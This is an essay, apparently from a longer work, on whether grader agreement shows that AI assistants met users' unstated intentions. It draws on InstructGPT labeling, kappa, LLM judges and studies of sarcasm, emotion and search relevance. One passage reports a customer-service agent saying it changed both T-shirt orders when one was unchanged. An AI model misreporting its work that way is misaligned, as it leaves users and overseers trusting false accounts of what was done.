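OpenAI's InstructGPT is now an old model, but it shows the problem clearly because its developers said they wanted it to do what users meant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how they built it from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. They collected prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's system and hired about 40 contractors, called labelers. The labelers wrote example answers to some prompts and, for others, ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings, then trained InstructGPT to produce outputs that the second model scored highly.

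Labelers had instructions to infer, as best they could, what the writer of each prompt intended, and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. The main measure of success was how often labelers preferred one model's outputs to another's. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues called these rates "quite high" for such a complex task, and noted that researchers on an earlier summarization project had agreed 73% of the time.

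Section 3.6 of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* notes that the labelers "are not the users who generated the prompts", so a user could have intended something different from what a labeler understood by reading the prompt alone. Labelers also couldn't see where a prompt or an answer would be used, and most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each. The paper therefore describes its target as the "inferred user intention".

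The researchers first asked labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They kept the question of whether an output was what a stranger wanted, though answering it can require just as much speculation. In the final evaluations, they also told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. This policy is defensible, but it means a labeler could deliberately prefer an output that went against what the user had asked for.

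The agreement figures show that the labelers shared a standard. When the researchers trained models on the rankings of four-fifths of the labelers, the models predicted the remaining labelers' preferences 69.6% of the time, close to the 72.4% for labelers in the training set. But labelers can share a standard that didn't come from the users. The researchers had chosen the original labelers partly for agreeing with them on a practice task, wrote detailed instructions, and answered questions in a shared chat room. Screening can't fully explain the agreement, since a separate group of held-out labelers had not been screened and agreed with one another more often than the original group did.

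Language models now do much of the grading, often with a rubric, and people label a sample to check the LLM judge. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behavior in AI systems, reports that its judge agreed with six human annotators 86.7% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed 88.9%. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) finds that its judges agree with five experts about as well as the experts agree with one another, and takes this as support for using the judges on the whole benchmark.

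As with InstructGPT, an outsider reads the record, and researchers compare that outsider's judgment with those of other outsiders. This is a reasonable way to check whether a proposed scientific law is valid, because the person who typed the request has no special knowledge of that. Agreement among outsiders is much weaker evidence about whether the requester got what they wanted.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

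*Percentage agreement*, the share of items to which two graders give the same label, can be misleading when one label is very common. Suppose two graders each pass 90 letters out of 100. If they chose which letters to pass at random, they would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, for 82% agreement. Agreement of 86% is therefore only slightly better than chance.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance from how often each grader uses each label, then

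κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. In the example it is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the 88.9% agreement between people corresponds to a kappa of 0.76. Ouyang and colleagues reported only percentages for their labelers. Their 72.6% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.45 if each comparison had two possible verdicts and labelers chose each equally often. *Krippendorff's alpha* extends the idea to several graders and to numerical ratings, where a small disagreement counts for less than a large one.

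Some measures of agreement among graders correct for agreement by chance. They use only the graders' labels, so they can't correct for a mistaken assumption about the user that the graders share.

Disagreement between graders limits how accurate they can be. If an item has a single right answer and two graders disagree about it, at most one of them is right. If they agree on a share *a* of such items, their average accuracy therefore can't exceed (1 + *a*)/2. If every InstructGPT user had a definite preference between outputs, the training labelers could have matched it at most 86.3% of the time. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because two graders can give the same wrong answer on every item.

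### Five graders and one default

The cover letter example used invented shares, in which 50% of applicants want the paragraph kept whole, 30% want it left out, and 20% want it reduced to a sentence. If five careful graders all choose the most likely wish and write "keep it whole", they agree completely but are right about only half the applicants.

Now suppose the project's instructions say, "When in doubt, leave out personal explanations." All five graders write "leave it out", so they still agree completely, but they are right about only 30% of the applicants. If there were no instructions and each grader guessed in proportion to how common the goals are, agreement would fall to 38%.

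| How each grader chooses | Two graders agree | A grader is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always names the commonest goal | 100% | 50% |
| Follows an instruction to leave out personal explanations | 100% | 30% |
| Guesses in proportion to how common the goals are | 38% | 38% |

The graders who disagree are right more often than those who follow the instruction, though the graders in the top row do better still. A project manager who saw only the agreement figures could not tell the top two rows apart, and would have a reason to prefer the instruction to guessing.

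Kappa does not reveal the problem either. If every label is the same, chance agreement is also 100% and kappa is undefined. Kappa is defined if the test also includes an equal number of letters whose records make "leave it out" the most common goal, again with a share of one half. The five graders then use two labels and agree every time, so kappa is exactly 1, but they are still right only half the time.

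### Satisfied conversations that failed

Researchers can rarely check whether graders who agree have missed something, because they usually have nothing else to compare the labels with. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a September study from Amazon, did have a comparison, because it used a benchmark with a largely automatic check of whether a customer-service agent completed its task. In this benchmark, a language model plays the customer, and the test's author sets the task, such as changing an order or a flight.

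Three raters independently read 150 of these conversations and rated the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 7. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.79. Two LLM judges reproduced their ratings well enough to pass by the usual standard. The judges' rank correlations with the human ratings were 0.85 and 0.83, where 1 means exactly the same order, and the human raters' own figure was 0.85.

The raters gave 40 conversations a score of 5 or more, and the agent had failed at the task in 23 of them (57.5%). The failure rate among all 150 conversations was 57.3%, so the raters' satisfaction did not indicate whether the agent had done the customer's task. One customer asked the agent to change every pending T-shirt order to a purple one. The agent reported that it had made both changes, and the raters gave the conversation an average score of 5.5, but one order had not changed.

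With only 40 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from roughly 42% to 71%, so a modest relationship between satisfaction and success, in either direction, could have gone unnoticed. But across all 150 conversations, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.15), and ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return did not track success either.

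This doesn't mean the raters were careless. They saw only the text that the customer would have seen, and they were told to rate the feeling of being served rather than the mechanics. They did this consistently, but whether customers got what they came for is a different question, and their ratings are not evidence about it.

Bodhwani and colleagues also ran LLM judges that received the customer's goal and a record of the agent's actions. In a larger set of conversations, 40.2% had failed, but the failure rate was only 20.0% among those approved by the main judge of this kind. They conclude that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it receives, not on how capable it is. These judges also had instructions to look for task completion, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of evidence, but it is consistent with the limit on what anyone can infer from a record.

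Good judges can make mistakes when they are asked the wrong question, even if the evidence is available. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines a study of cooperating AI agents that meant to count false assertions. Its judge counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's error. Three capable judges made the same mistake when the researchers scored them the same way, so their agreement would have made the result look more trustworthy than it was.

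### Guessing what somebody else would prefer

The *GAUGE* raters described how a conversation felt, but graders who have to guess another person's preference may agree much less. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), one language model played users with assigned personalities, such as extraverted or disagreeable, while another helped them find hotels and restaurants. Two human annotators judged each of 175 pairs of conversations, choosing which assistant the user would have found more satisfying, or "About the same". They agreed 47.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.19.

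If each user had a definite preference, the annotators could have identified it at most 74% of the time on average, even if every answer they agreed on was right. Some of the disagreement was about when to call a tie, which annotators did in 22% of ratings. Without ties, they agreed 65.1% of the time and kappa rose to 0.30.

Two LLM judges agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed with each other: 59.0% of the time with ties and 76.3% without. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues accurately describe the judges as reliable proxies for human observers. They acknowledge that no real user rated anything and call what they measured "presumed satisfaction". The higher agreement therefore doesn't show that the judges understood the users better than the annotators did.

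A simpler explanation is that a judge can get these results just by predicting the typical annotator, without knowing anything further about the user. Suppose each annotator gives the more popular answer 77.5% of the time on every pair without a tie. Two annotators would then agree 65.1% of the time, counting cases where both give the popular answer and cases where both give the unpopular one. A judge that always gave the popular answer would agree with a single annotator 77.5% of the time, close to the 76.3% observed. This is only a rough check, because real pairs vary in difficulty.

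A similar effect appears when researchers compare a judge's ratings with the average of several people's ratings. Averaging removes some individual quirks, so the judge may agree with the average better than the people agree with one another. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, notes this effect in its own results and warns against concluding that its judges outperformed its experts. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) describes human agreement as a "practical ceiling" for automated scorers on subjective rubrics. The persona study shows that a judge can exceed this ceiling, but exceeding it is not evidence that the judge has understood the user.

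### Keeping every grader's label

Some researchers would rather keep disagreement than remove it. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses the term *human label variation* for differences between labels that are all plausible, not slips of attention. A grader may be unsure, an item may be ambiguous, or several answers may be correct. In one of her examples, a person is asked whether everything is OK and replies "I'm just mad at my agent", which could mean yes or no. Plank urges dataset makers to publish every grader's label instead of only the majority label, and to compare models with the whole distribution of answers, called a *soft label*.

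Soft labels are a real improvement on majority voting, which treats a request that split graders six to four the same as one on which all ten agreed. But a soft label gives the distribution of graders' opinions, which can differ from the distribution among users. Suppose that of ten graders who read the cover letter request, seven would keep the paragraph, two would leave it out, and one would reduce it to a sentence. The soft label is then 70%, 20% and 10%, even if the shares among applicants are 50%, 30% and 20%. Graders who had been out of work themselves might split differently, which would change the soft label even though no applicant had changed their mind.

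Even if the graders' split matched the applicants' exactly, a test author would know how common each goal was but not which one this applicant had. And when five graders all choose the most probable reading, the soft label puts 100% on "keep it whole", even though half the applicants want something else.

Chew and colleagues extend their model so that each annotator can have an individual truth. That makes sense for tasks such as detecting hate speech, where researchers may want to know how different people see a comment. When the task is to satisfy a request, the individual truth that matters is the requester's, and the requester isn't one of the annotators.

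Wide disagreement among graders can still be a useful warning that the record leaves the user's goal unclear. The test author could then look for more context or score the item separately.

### What a rubric settles

A rubric replaces one broad judgement with several narrower ones, which are easier to make consistently. For the cover letter, it might require that the letter fit on one page, use legible type, invent no facts, and explain any gap in employment. A grader can check each of these quickly, and two graders will rarely disagree.

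The last criterion is the rubric writer's guess about what the applicant wanted. Every grader has to apply it, so they can no longer disagree about it. If the applicant wanted the gap left out, a suitable letter would now fail, even as agreement among graders rose.

Rubrics do help with criteria that don't depend on the requester's private wishes. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, the judge and the experts reached a kappa of 0.82 on whether submissions passed validity checks. Results are less consistent for criteria about particular people. *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of responses to health misinformation, had three doctoral students check an LLM judge's ratings. The students agreed least, both with one another and with the judge, on "personalized grounding". But agreement was among the strongest on "tailored actionability", which also sounds specific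 to the user.

A shared rubric also doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, human raters and an LLM judge used the same rubrics, but the judge's scores correlated with the raters' average at 0.58 for image generation, 0.17 for outreach and 0.16 for making up acronyms. Even high correlations would have shown only that the judge and the raters applied the criteria similarly, not that the criteria were the user's.

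### Is a reasonable reader's interpretation good enough?

A test author might accept all this and reply that a benchmark shouldn't depend on users' unstated intentions. The system had the same record as the graders, so it seems unfair to mark it down for leaving out the paragraph if a reasonable reader would not have known that the applicant wanted it kept. Common-law courts treat contracts similarly, generally holding people to what their words would convey to a reasonable person, not to what they privately meant. The test author can add that for plain requests, a reasonable reader's interpretation matches the requester's anyway.

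The reading that graders attribute to a user is a legitimate standard for comparing systems. A system that returns the applicant's letter in seven-point type has missed something a competent reader would have caught, and graders can establish this without consulting the applicant. Many requests are also plain. Plank accepts that a single label makes sense for questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?", on which people largely agree. A single label works there because the answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

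However, the defense justifies a narrower claim than test authors may want to make. If a system did what a reasonable reader would expect, it was competent, but users may still not have gotten what they wanted, and a company choosing between two assistants usually cares about users' satisfaction. Even the claim about competence depends on which readers count as reasonable. InstructGPT's labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, paid to follow OpenAI's instructions. Their default assumptions may be sensible and still differ from those of a nurse in Lagos or a retired teacher in Lyon.

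A reasonable reader would also sometimes leave the final choice to the user. A thoughtful friend asked to cut the cover letter might say, "I've kept the bit about your time out of work, but tell me if you'd rather lose it." Graders who settle on one reading before scoring may treat that sentence as clutter. A fair reasonable-reader standard would have to reward it, because it is a good response to a request that leaves the matter open.

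Plain requests may make up less of a benchmark than the defense assumes. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) finds that benchmarks are full of requests that leave out important details, and argues that this can make judgements of quality arbitrary. It proposes giving graders follow-up questions and answers that specify what a user might have wanted. Because the answers are synthetic, they make the grading standard explicit but don't reveal what the original user meant.

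Agreement also can't show which requests are plain. Graders will all agree on the capital of Italy, and they may all agree on the paragraph on the gap because they share a default interpretation. To tell these cases apart, someone has to ask the people who wrote the requests what they meant and compare their answers with the graders'.

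## How often do outsiders misread what an author meant?

To learn whether graders have read a request correctly, someone has to ask the person who wrote it. Few researchers have done this for requests to AI systems, but more have done it for web searches, instructions to paid workers, tweets and messages to customer service. Some of these are much more like the request "Cut this cover letter to one page" than others, so the studies' error rates can't simply be averaged.

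### Searchers and assessors

Like a request to an assistant, a search query is short and serves a purpose it doesn't state. For *Task Behaviors During Web Search* (2009), Russell, Tang and colleagues at Google labelled 700 complete search sessions and identified seven basic kinds of task behaviour. They then had 23 searchers label 252 days of their own sessions. From these two studies, they concluded that searchers label their own sessions best. Outsiders and automatic classifiers had trouble even telling where one task ended and the next began. Because the searchers labelled their own sessions rather than the original 700, the studies show that the job is hard for outsiders but don't provide an error rate. Outsiders had this difficulty although a whole session gives them far more information than a single request does.

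Researchers who evaluate search engines have compared authors and outsiders more directly. In TREC, a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the person who wrote a query usually judges which documents are relevant to it. Ellen Voorhees of NIST had two other assessors judge the same documents for about 50 queries and published the results in 2000. She measured overlap, the number of documents that two people both called relevant divided by the number that at least one of them did. The author's overlap with the other assessors was 42% and 49%. If an author and an outsider each pick 100 documents and have 60 in common, the outsider has found 60% of what the author wanted, but their overlap is only 60/140, or 43%.

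The two outsiders' judgements overlapped by 43%, about as much as they did with the author's, so there is little sign that outsiders shared a default reading that the author didn't. Voorhees also found that replacing the author's judgements with another assessor's hardly changed the ranking of the search engines. A benchmark that only needs to rank systems may therefore still work despite a lot of misreading, if the misreading hurts every system about equally.

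In 2008, Peter Bailey and colleagues tested the limits of that tolerance by comparing judgments from three groups: people who had written the queries, people who knew the subject but had not written the queries, and people to whom neither applied. Agreement between the groups was low, and changing the group shifted search engines' scores and rankings by small but consistent amounts. They concluded that the third group might not be able to replace the query writers.

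Judging relevance is much like grading an assistant's answer, because the assessor has to decide whether a document would serve somebody else's need. The main difference is that people often write the queries for relevance judging specifically for the evaluation. A job applicant asking an assistant for help has more at stake, and probably has more in mind that they don't write down.

### One question, two requesters

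For *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021), Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to answer yes-or-no questions about pictures of dogs. The researchers played the requester and gave each question two different intended meanings. In one version, "Is there a toy dog in this image?" came from someone who wanted children's toys for an online shop. In the other, it came from someone who wanted small breeds such as Chihuahuas, which are also known as toy dogs. The researchers hadn't known about this second meaning until a worker, asked to find ambiguous pictures, sent them one of a Chihuahua.

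Nine workers took part in each version of each task. The table shows the share of answers that matched what the requester meant, first with the question alone and then with short clarifications from the requester.

| Question | What the requester meant to include | Question alone | With clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | Dogs of any size | 75.6% | 91.0% |
| Is there a dog? | Dogs, plus similar animals such as wolves and foxes | 70.1% | 91.0% |
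| Is there a fake dog? | Animals that people mistake for dogs | 47.8% | 79.0% |
| Is there a fake dog? | Cartoons, toys, robots, statues and objects | 78.7% | 87.0% |
| Is there a toy dog? | Small breeds | 69.1% | 91.0% |
| Is there a toy dog? | Stuffed toys and robots | 92.9% | 96.9% |

With the question alone, workers were right 72% of the time on average. For toy dogs, both groups of workers read the same question about pictures from the same set of 40, but one group scored 93% and the other 69%. On a picture of a Chihuahua or a stuffed toy, an answer that was right for one requester was wrong for the other. The group that scored 93% did better because its default reading happened to match what its requester wanted, not because it had any special insight into that requester's intent.

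Taking a majority vote didn't fix this. In another condition, workers saw a few randomly chosen examples along with the question. In two of the six tasks, they labeled only 42% of the ambiguous images correctly, compared with 99% and 87% of the clear ones. The majority answer of nine workers was also right less than half the time on the ambiguous images. Pradhan and colleagues note that studies typically use only three or five workers.

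The clarifications worked much better. Workers searched the web for borderline cases and gave each a short name, such as "robot dog". With a few clicks, the requester marked some of them as included or excluded, and the researchers added those decisions to the instructions. Average accuracy rose to 89%, compared with 78% for random examples. Workers also applied what they learned to new cases. In the task that included wolves and foxes, they initially excluded stuffed toys only 22% of the time. After learning that the requester didn't want robot dogs, they excluded stuffed toys every time, though nobody had mentioned them. They had more trouble with the wolves and foxes themselves, where accuracy rose from 37% to 74%.

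This task is the closest in form to reading a request of any in these studies, since the workers were trying to carry out someone else's instruction. But the average error of 28% is a poor guide to everyday requests, because the researchers chose borderline images and some unintuitive intentions. The goals were also unusually easy to explain, as each was a rule for sorting pictures into two groups, whereas a few examples might not convey how an applicant feels about three years out of work.

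### Sarcasm

Sarcasm is a useful test because the literal and intended meanings differ, and the author knows which one applies. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets that they had already posted. Each user also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it to make the same point sincerely. A trained linguist checked the explanations and discarded the unclear ones, which left 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 non-sarcastic ones.

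Three outsiders then labelled each tweet in a test set, and the majority label became their verdict. The test set was supposed to be a fifth of the data, about 897 tweets, but the published comparison adds up to only 459.

| | Outsiders: sarcastic | Outsiders: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| Total | 111 | 348 | 459 |

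The outsiders missed 26 of the 87 tweets (30%) that their authors meant sarcastically. Of the 111 tweets that the outsiders called sarcastic, 50 (45%) were sincere. They agreed with the authors on 383 of the 459 tweets (83%), but this overstates how well they recognized sarcasm, because calling every tweet sincere would have produced 81% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.51.

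Pairs of outsiders agreed less than that, with kappas of 0.36 to 0.39. The comparison is slightly uneven because a vote among three people removes some individual mistakes. Still, it shows that graders' combined verdict can have value even when agreement among them is low.

The figure of 45% depends heavily on how common sarcasm is. In this sample, almost one tweet in five was sarcastic, and the outsiders wrongly saw sarcasm in 13% of the sincere tweets. If they made errors at the same rates in a collection where only one tweet in 20 was sarcastic, about 78% of the tweets they called sarcastic would be sincere. The same could happen with requests, where a grader who often suspects an unusual purpose will usually be wrong to do so if such purposes are rare.

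Before *iSarcasm*, many researchers used hashtags such as #sarcasm as a substitute for asking the author. Oprea and Magdy examined an older dataset whose creators had removed these hashtags before annotators saw the tweets. Of the 831 retrievable tweets that had carried one, annotators had labelled 58% as not sarcastic. People probably miss sarcasm less often than this suggests. Authors may add the hashtag because the sarcasm wouldn't be clear from the text alone, and a tweet complaining about sarcasm can carry it too.

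In a companion paper, *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) trained programs to predict whether a tweet was sarcastic from its author's earlier tweets, without seeing the tweet itself. They scored the programs by F1, which combines *precision* (the share of predicted cases that were right) with *recall* (the share of true cases the program found) and has a maximum of 1. On 701 tweets from the older dataset, the best program scored 0.83 at predicting the authors' hashtags but only 0.55 at predicting the annotators' labels. Oprea and Magdy take this as a sign that an author's history reveals what the author intended, but not how others will see it.

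The difference between 0.83 and 0.55 is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it could come from how common the sarcastic label is in each set. F1 tends to be higher when the label is more common, and 58% of these tweets had a hashtag, while annotators called only 27% sarcastic. If the scores are for the sarcastic class, as is usual, a program that called every tweet sarcastic would get 0.73 on the hashtags and 0.43 on the annotators' labels.

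Oprea and Magdy (2020), in *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online*, then tested whether readers understand sarcasm better when they resemble the author. They gave tweets to groups of annotators with different backgrounds. Some annotators saw only the text, while others could also look at the author's profile and the surrounding tweets. Age and being a native English speaker both affected whether readers recognised sarcasm as the author intended. The paper's abstract lists country as a third factor, but its introduction lists gender instead. With the extra context, being a native speaker mattered less, but age still had a significant effect. So context can make up for some differences in background, though apparently not all.

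### Emotions

For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States. Each author marked the emotions in their own posts, choosing as many as they liked from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people and five language models then labelled each post. Three of the people shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these.

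The researchers compared each group's majority vote with the author's labels. The scores below are averages across emotions, so a rare one such as grief counts as much as joy.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a similar background to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People with a different background | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Five language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

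These scores are low, and a shared background raised them only slightly. The models scored higher than either human group only because their recall was higher. They named more emotions overall and so found more of those the authors had marked, but their labels were right about as often as the humans' labels.

The voting rule may have contributed to this advantage. An emotion counted only if most of the group had chosen it, so if three people had each picked a different emotion for the same post, such as "joy", "excitement" and "optimism", the post would have received no label. The models agreed with one another more than the people did, so they would have lost fewer labels to this rule. Giving the models the author's age, gender and race made a statistically significant difference to their scores, but Li and colleagues describe the practical improvement as minimal.

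The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now several generations old. Newer ones may well do better, particularly on posts where the clues are subtle but present. Some posts had few clues. One author introduced a pet dove called Toki, added a smiley, and labelled the post as love, excitement and optimism. Other posts came from discussions on Reddit, and nobody labelling them could see what the author was replying to. Some authors marked "neutral" on posts that sounded emotional. Some of the authors' labels also looked careless, which would make the outsiders seem worse at reading the posts than they were.

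*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) compared how well outsiders agreed with each other and with the writers about the emotions in customer service messages. In the study, 179 people chatted with what they believed was a computer program about problems with things such as a flight or a phone contract. Human operators actually wrote the replies and tried to steer each conversation towards a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant end. Afterwards, participants labelled the emotions in their own messages from the first conversation, and three outsiders labelled the same 838 messages.

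The outsiders agreed with one another moderately well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61), but their average agreement with the participants was only 0.21. Measuring agreement among the outsiders alone would not have revealed this gap.

The outsiders agreed almost perfectly on which messages expressed gratitude (0.96), presumably because those messages contained words like "thank you". But of the messages that either a participant or an outsider labelled as grateful, both chose the label for only 28%, and the outsider alone chose it for 56%. People say "thank you" to a company they are annoyed with, and participants may not have counted ordinary politeness as an emotion. In more than 70% of cases of relief, by contrast, only the participant reported it.

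Part of the gap between 0.61 and 0.21 probably reflects different ideas of what the labels meant rather than misreading. The outsiders used "desire" for customers who wanted something, and 91% of the instances of that label came from them alone. A customer asking about a refund may not think of desire as an emotion. Such differences are a problem for benchmarks too, because graders who share instructions can come to use words differently from the people whose messages they grade.

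### People who used an AI research tool

The study closest to assistant benchmarks involved people with their own questions for an AI system. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built MyScholarQA, a tool that answers research questions by finding and summarising scientific papers. It first writes a profile of the user's interests based on papers the user has chosen. Then it suggests ways to tailor the answer, such as adding a section on a particular method, and writes a report that follows the suggestions the user accepts.

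The researchers began with the usual kind of test, which used invented users and an LLM judge. The tool scored best or second-best on four of five measures of report quality. For most of the measures, one of the paper's authors also rated a sample of 30 to 50 examples to check the judge. On the yes-or-no measures, the author and the judge agreed between 82% and 97% of the time, and most benchmark evaluations would have ended there.

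They then interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each. Each participant brought three questions and five papers for the tool to work from, then commented on what it produced. Participants were satisfied with 73% of the 1,044 items they judged. One participant in an earlier pilot said that the profile captured what they had in mind "but haven't expressed". But the dissatisfied comments revealed nine common flaws that none of the original measures had detected. Some profiles generalized a habit from one paper to all the user's work. Some suggestions would have narrowed the search too much or drifted away from what the user had asked. Reports were often too vague to help someone who already knew the field.

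The researchers tested whether telling LLM judges about these flaws would let them predict if a user had liked an item. They gave four judges a definition of each flaw, six examples and the same material the user had seen, including the user's papers. For every item a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, so always answering "liked" would be right 67% of the time. None of the judges did significantly better than that, and giving them fewer examples or removing the definitions didn't help.

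The judges' verdicts may still have contained some information about the users. For example, a judge that caught half of the disliked items and wrongly rejected a quarter of the liked ones would also be right 67% of the time. The statistical test could also have missed a small advantage. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt, or a model trained on more user ratings, might succeed. But a company that used these judges unchanged would have learned very little about what its users disliked.

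The users were asking an assistant real questions, and they judged the answers themselves. But their judgments measured satisfaction rather than whether the system had understood them. A system that knows exactly what a user wants can still write a vague report, and some users rejected suggestions because they doubted the tool could carry them out. The result is therefore better evidence about whether judges can predict a user's verdict than about whether they can identify a user's goal.

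Such studies are also uncommon. Balepur and colleagues examined 31 papers on personalising language models from a leading 2025 conference. Eighteen used LLM judges, and ten of those checked whether the judges were reliable. Only two of the 31 ran a study with real users.

### How much of this applies to requests?

The largest improvement in any of these studies came when the requester marked a few borderline pictures, which raised the workers' average accuracy from 72% to 89%. Sharing an author's age group, gender and race raised the F1 for emotions from 0.28 to 0.32, and using language models raised it to 0.40. The tasks and measures differ, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern makes sense because a similar background or a better model may help predict what people like the author tend to want, while only the author can add what the record leaves out.

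Sarcasm and emotion probably make the problem look worse than it is for requests to an assistant. Someone who asks an assistant for help wants to be understood, so they have good reason to be clear. A sarcastic tweet often relies on followers who know the author, and part of the joke may be that strangers miss it. People who post about a pet dove aren't necessarily trying to tell anyone how they feel. The emotion study's 28 labels also made it easy to be slightly wrong, whereas many requests leave little doubt about what a good answer would be.

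In other ways, the sarcasm study was easier than grading a request. The outsiders knew they were looking for sarcasm and had only two answers to choose from, while nobody tells a grader that the hidden goal in the cover letter concerns the fourth paragraph. Oprea and Magdy also excluded tweets that depended on a picture, and recruited annotators who shared a country and gender so they would have similar ideas of what sarcasm is. Most importantly, a sarcastic author usually wants someone to notice and so leaves clues in the text, whereas an applicant who never thought to mention a paragraph leaves no clues about it.

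A misread goal doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. Suppose graders misread 30% of requesters, but the hidden goal affects the verdict on only a third of outputs because the rest are plainly good or bad. If that third is spread evenly across requests, at most 10% of verdicts will be wrong. As systems improve, they produce fewer plainly bad outputs, such as a letter in seven-point type, and more competent letters that differ in what they keep. If the hidden goal affected the verdict on 90% of outputs, up to 27% of verdicts could be wrong with graders still misreading 30% of requesters.

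Those errors might still cancel out when a benchmark compares systems, as they largely did in Voorhees's study, but only if they affect all the systems alike. If graders tend to assume that applicants want personal explanations removed, they will favour any assistant that makes the same assumption, and adding more letters to the test won't correct the ranking.

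## Can the user simply be asked?

Graders wouldn't have to guess what the applicant wanted done with the paragraph on the gap if the applicant had told them. Someone could ask the applicant before the assistant starts, when it delivers the letter, or weeks later, after the letter has gone to the employer. The applicant can give different answers each time, and being asked may change what they want.

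### Before the work

Before the assistant writes the letter, the applicant can state a purpose ("I need an interview, and they'll wonder about those three years") or answer a clarifying question. Either adds to the record, which raises the limit on how accurate a label can be.

Of the invented applicants from earlier, 50% want the paragraph kept whole, 30% want it left out and 20% want it reduced to a sentence, so the best label is right half the time. If the assistant asks, "Should the letter still mention your time out of work?", the 30% say no, which settles their goal. The other 70% say yes, and the best guess for them is still the whole paragraph, which is right for 50 in every 70. With these answers, the labeller is right about 80% of all applicants, and the average uncertainty about an applicant's goal falls from 1.49 bits to 0.60.

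Asking about paper size would not have helped the assistant learn about the gap. To ask about the gap itself, the assistant must already suspect that it matters. The assistant could ask "Is there anything I should keep?" without suspecting this, but the applicant would then have to think of the paragraph without a prompt, and may not do so until it is gone.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li and colleagues had language models interview people about their preferences, such as which articles they would like to read, and then predict their decisions in new cases. The interviews were often more informative than instructions people wrote unaided. Participants also reported that the questions raised considerations they hadn't anticipated. That helps someone who wants a good letter, but it makes it harder to tell what they originally meant, because the question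 may have prompted part of the answer. The wording can also influence the answer, since asking whether the letter should "still" mention the gap suggests that leaving it out is normal.

Giving assistants information about the user can also change which one looks better. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) rewrote programming exercises as if various invented users had written them. LLM judges then compared two models' answers from each user's point of view. For a beginner, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 won only 3% of comparisons with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on the original exercises, but 77% on the rewritten ones. Neutral rewording raised its win rate only to 6%. The judges had the same description of the beginner throughout, so the change came mainly from the information about the user in the rewritten exercises. The size of the effect is uncertain because human annotators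 and the judges agreed poorly on those exercises.

If a test includes the user's answer about what they meant, it measures whether a system can follow a stated goal, but not how the system would handle the original request alone or whether it would ask for clarification.

### On delivery

Once the letter is written, the applicant can rate it or choose between two versions. They can react to things they could not have listed in advance, such as an opening sentence that sounds unlike them. But a rating of two out of five doesn't identify the fault, and a choice identifies the goal only if the versions differ in few ways. If the only difference is that one version keeps the paragraph and the other drops it, the choice makes the applicant's goal almost explicit. If the versions also differ in tone, length and order, any of these differences could explain the choice.

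Public votes show some sign of this. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million votes between pairs of models and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the models' overall scores predicted. They explain this with an idea from the theory of choice, that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ.

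Offering a choice also changes the applicant's standard. Someone who sees only a letter without the paragraph may assume there was no room for it and send the letter. A second version that fits the paragraph in shows them there was room. If both versions drop the paragraph, the applicant may pick the better one even though they would never send either.

### Votes in public arenas

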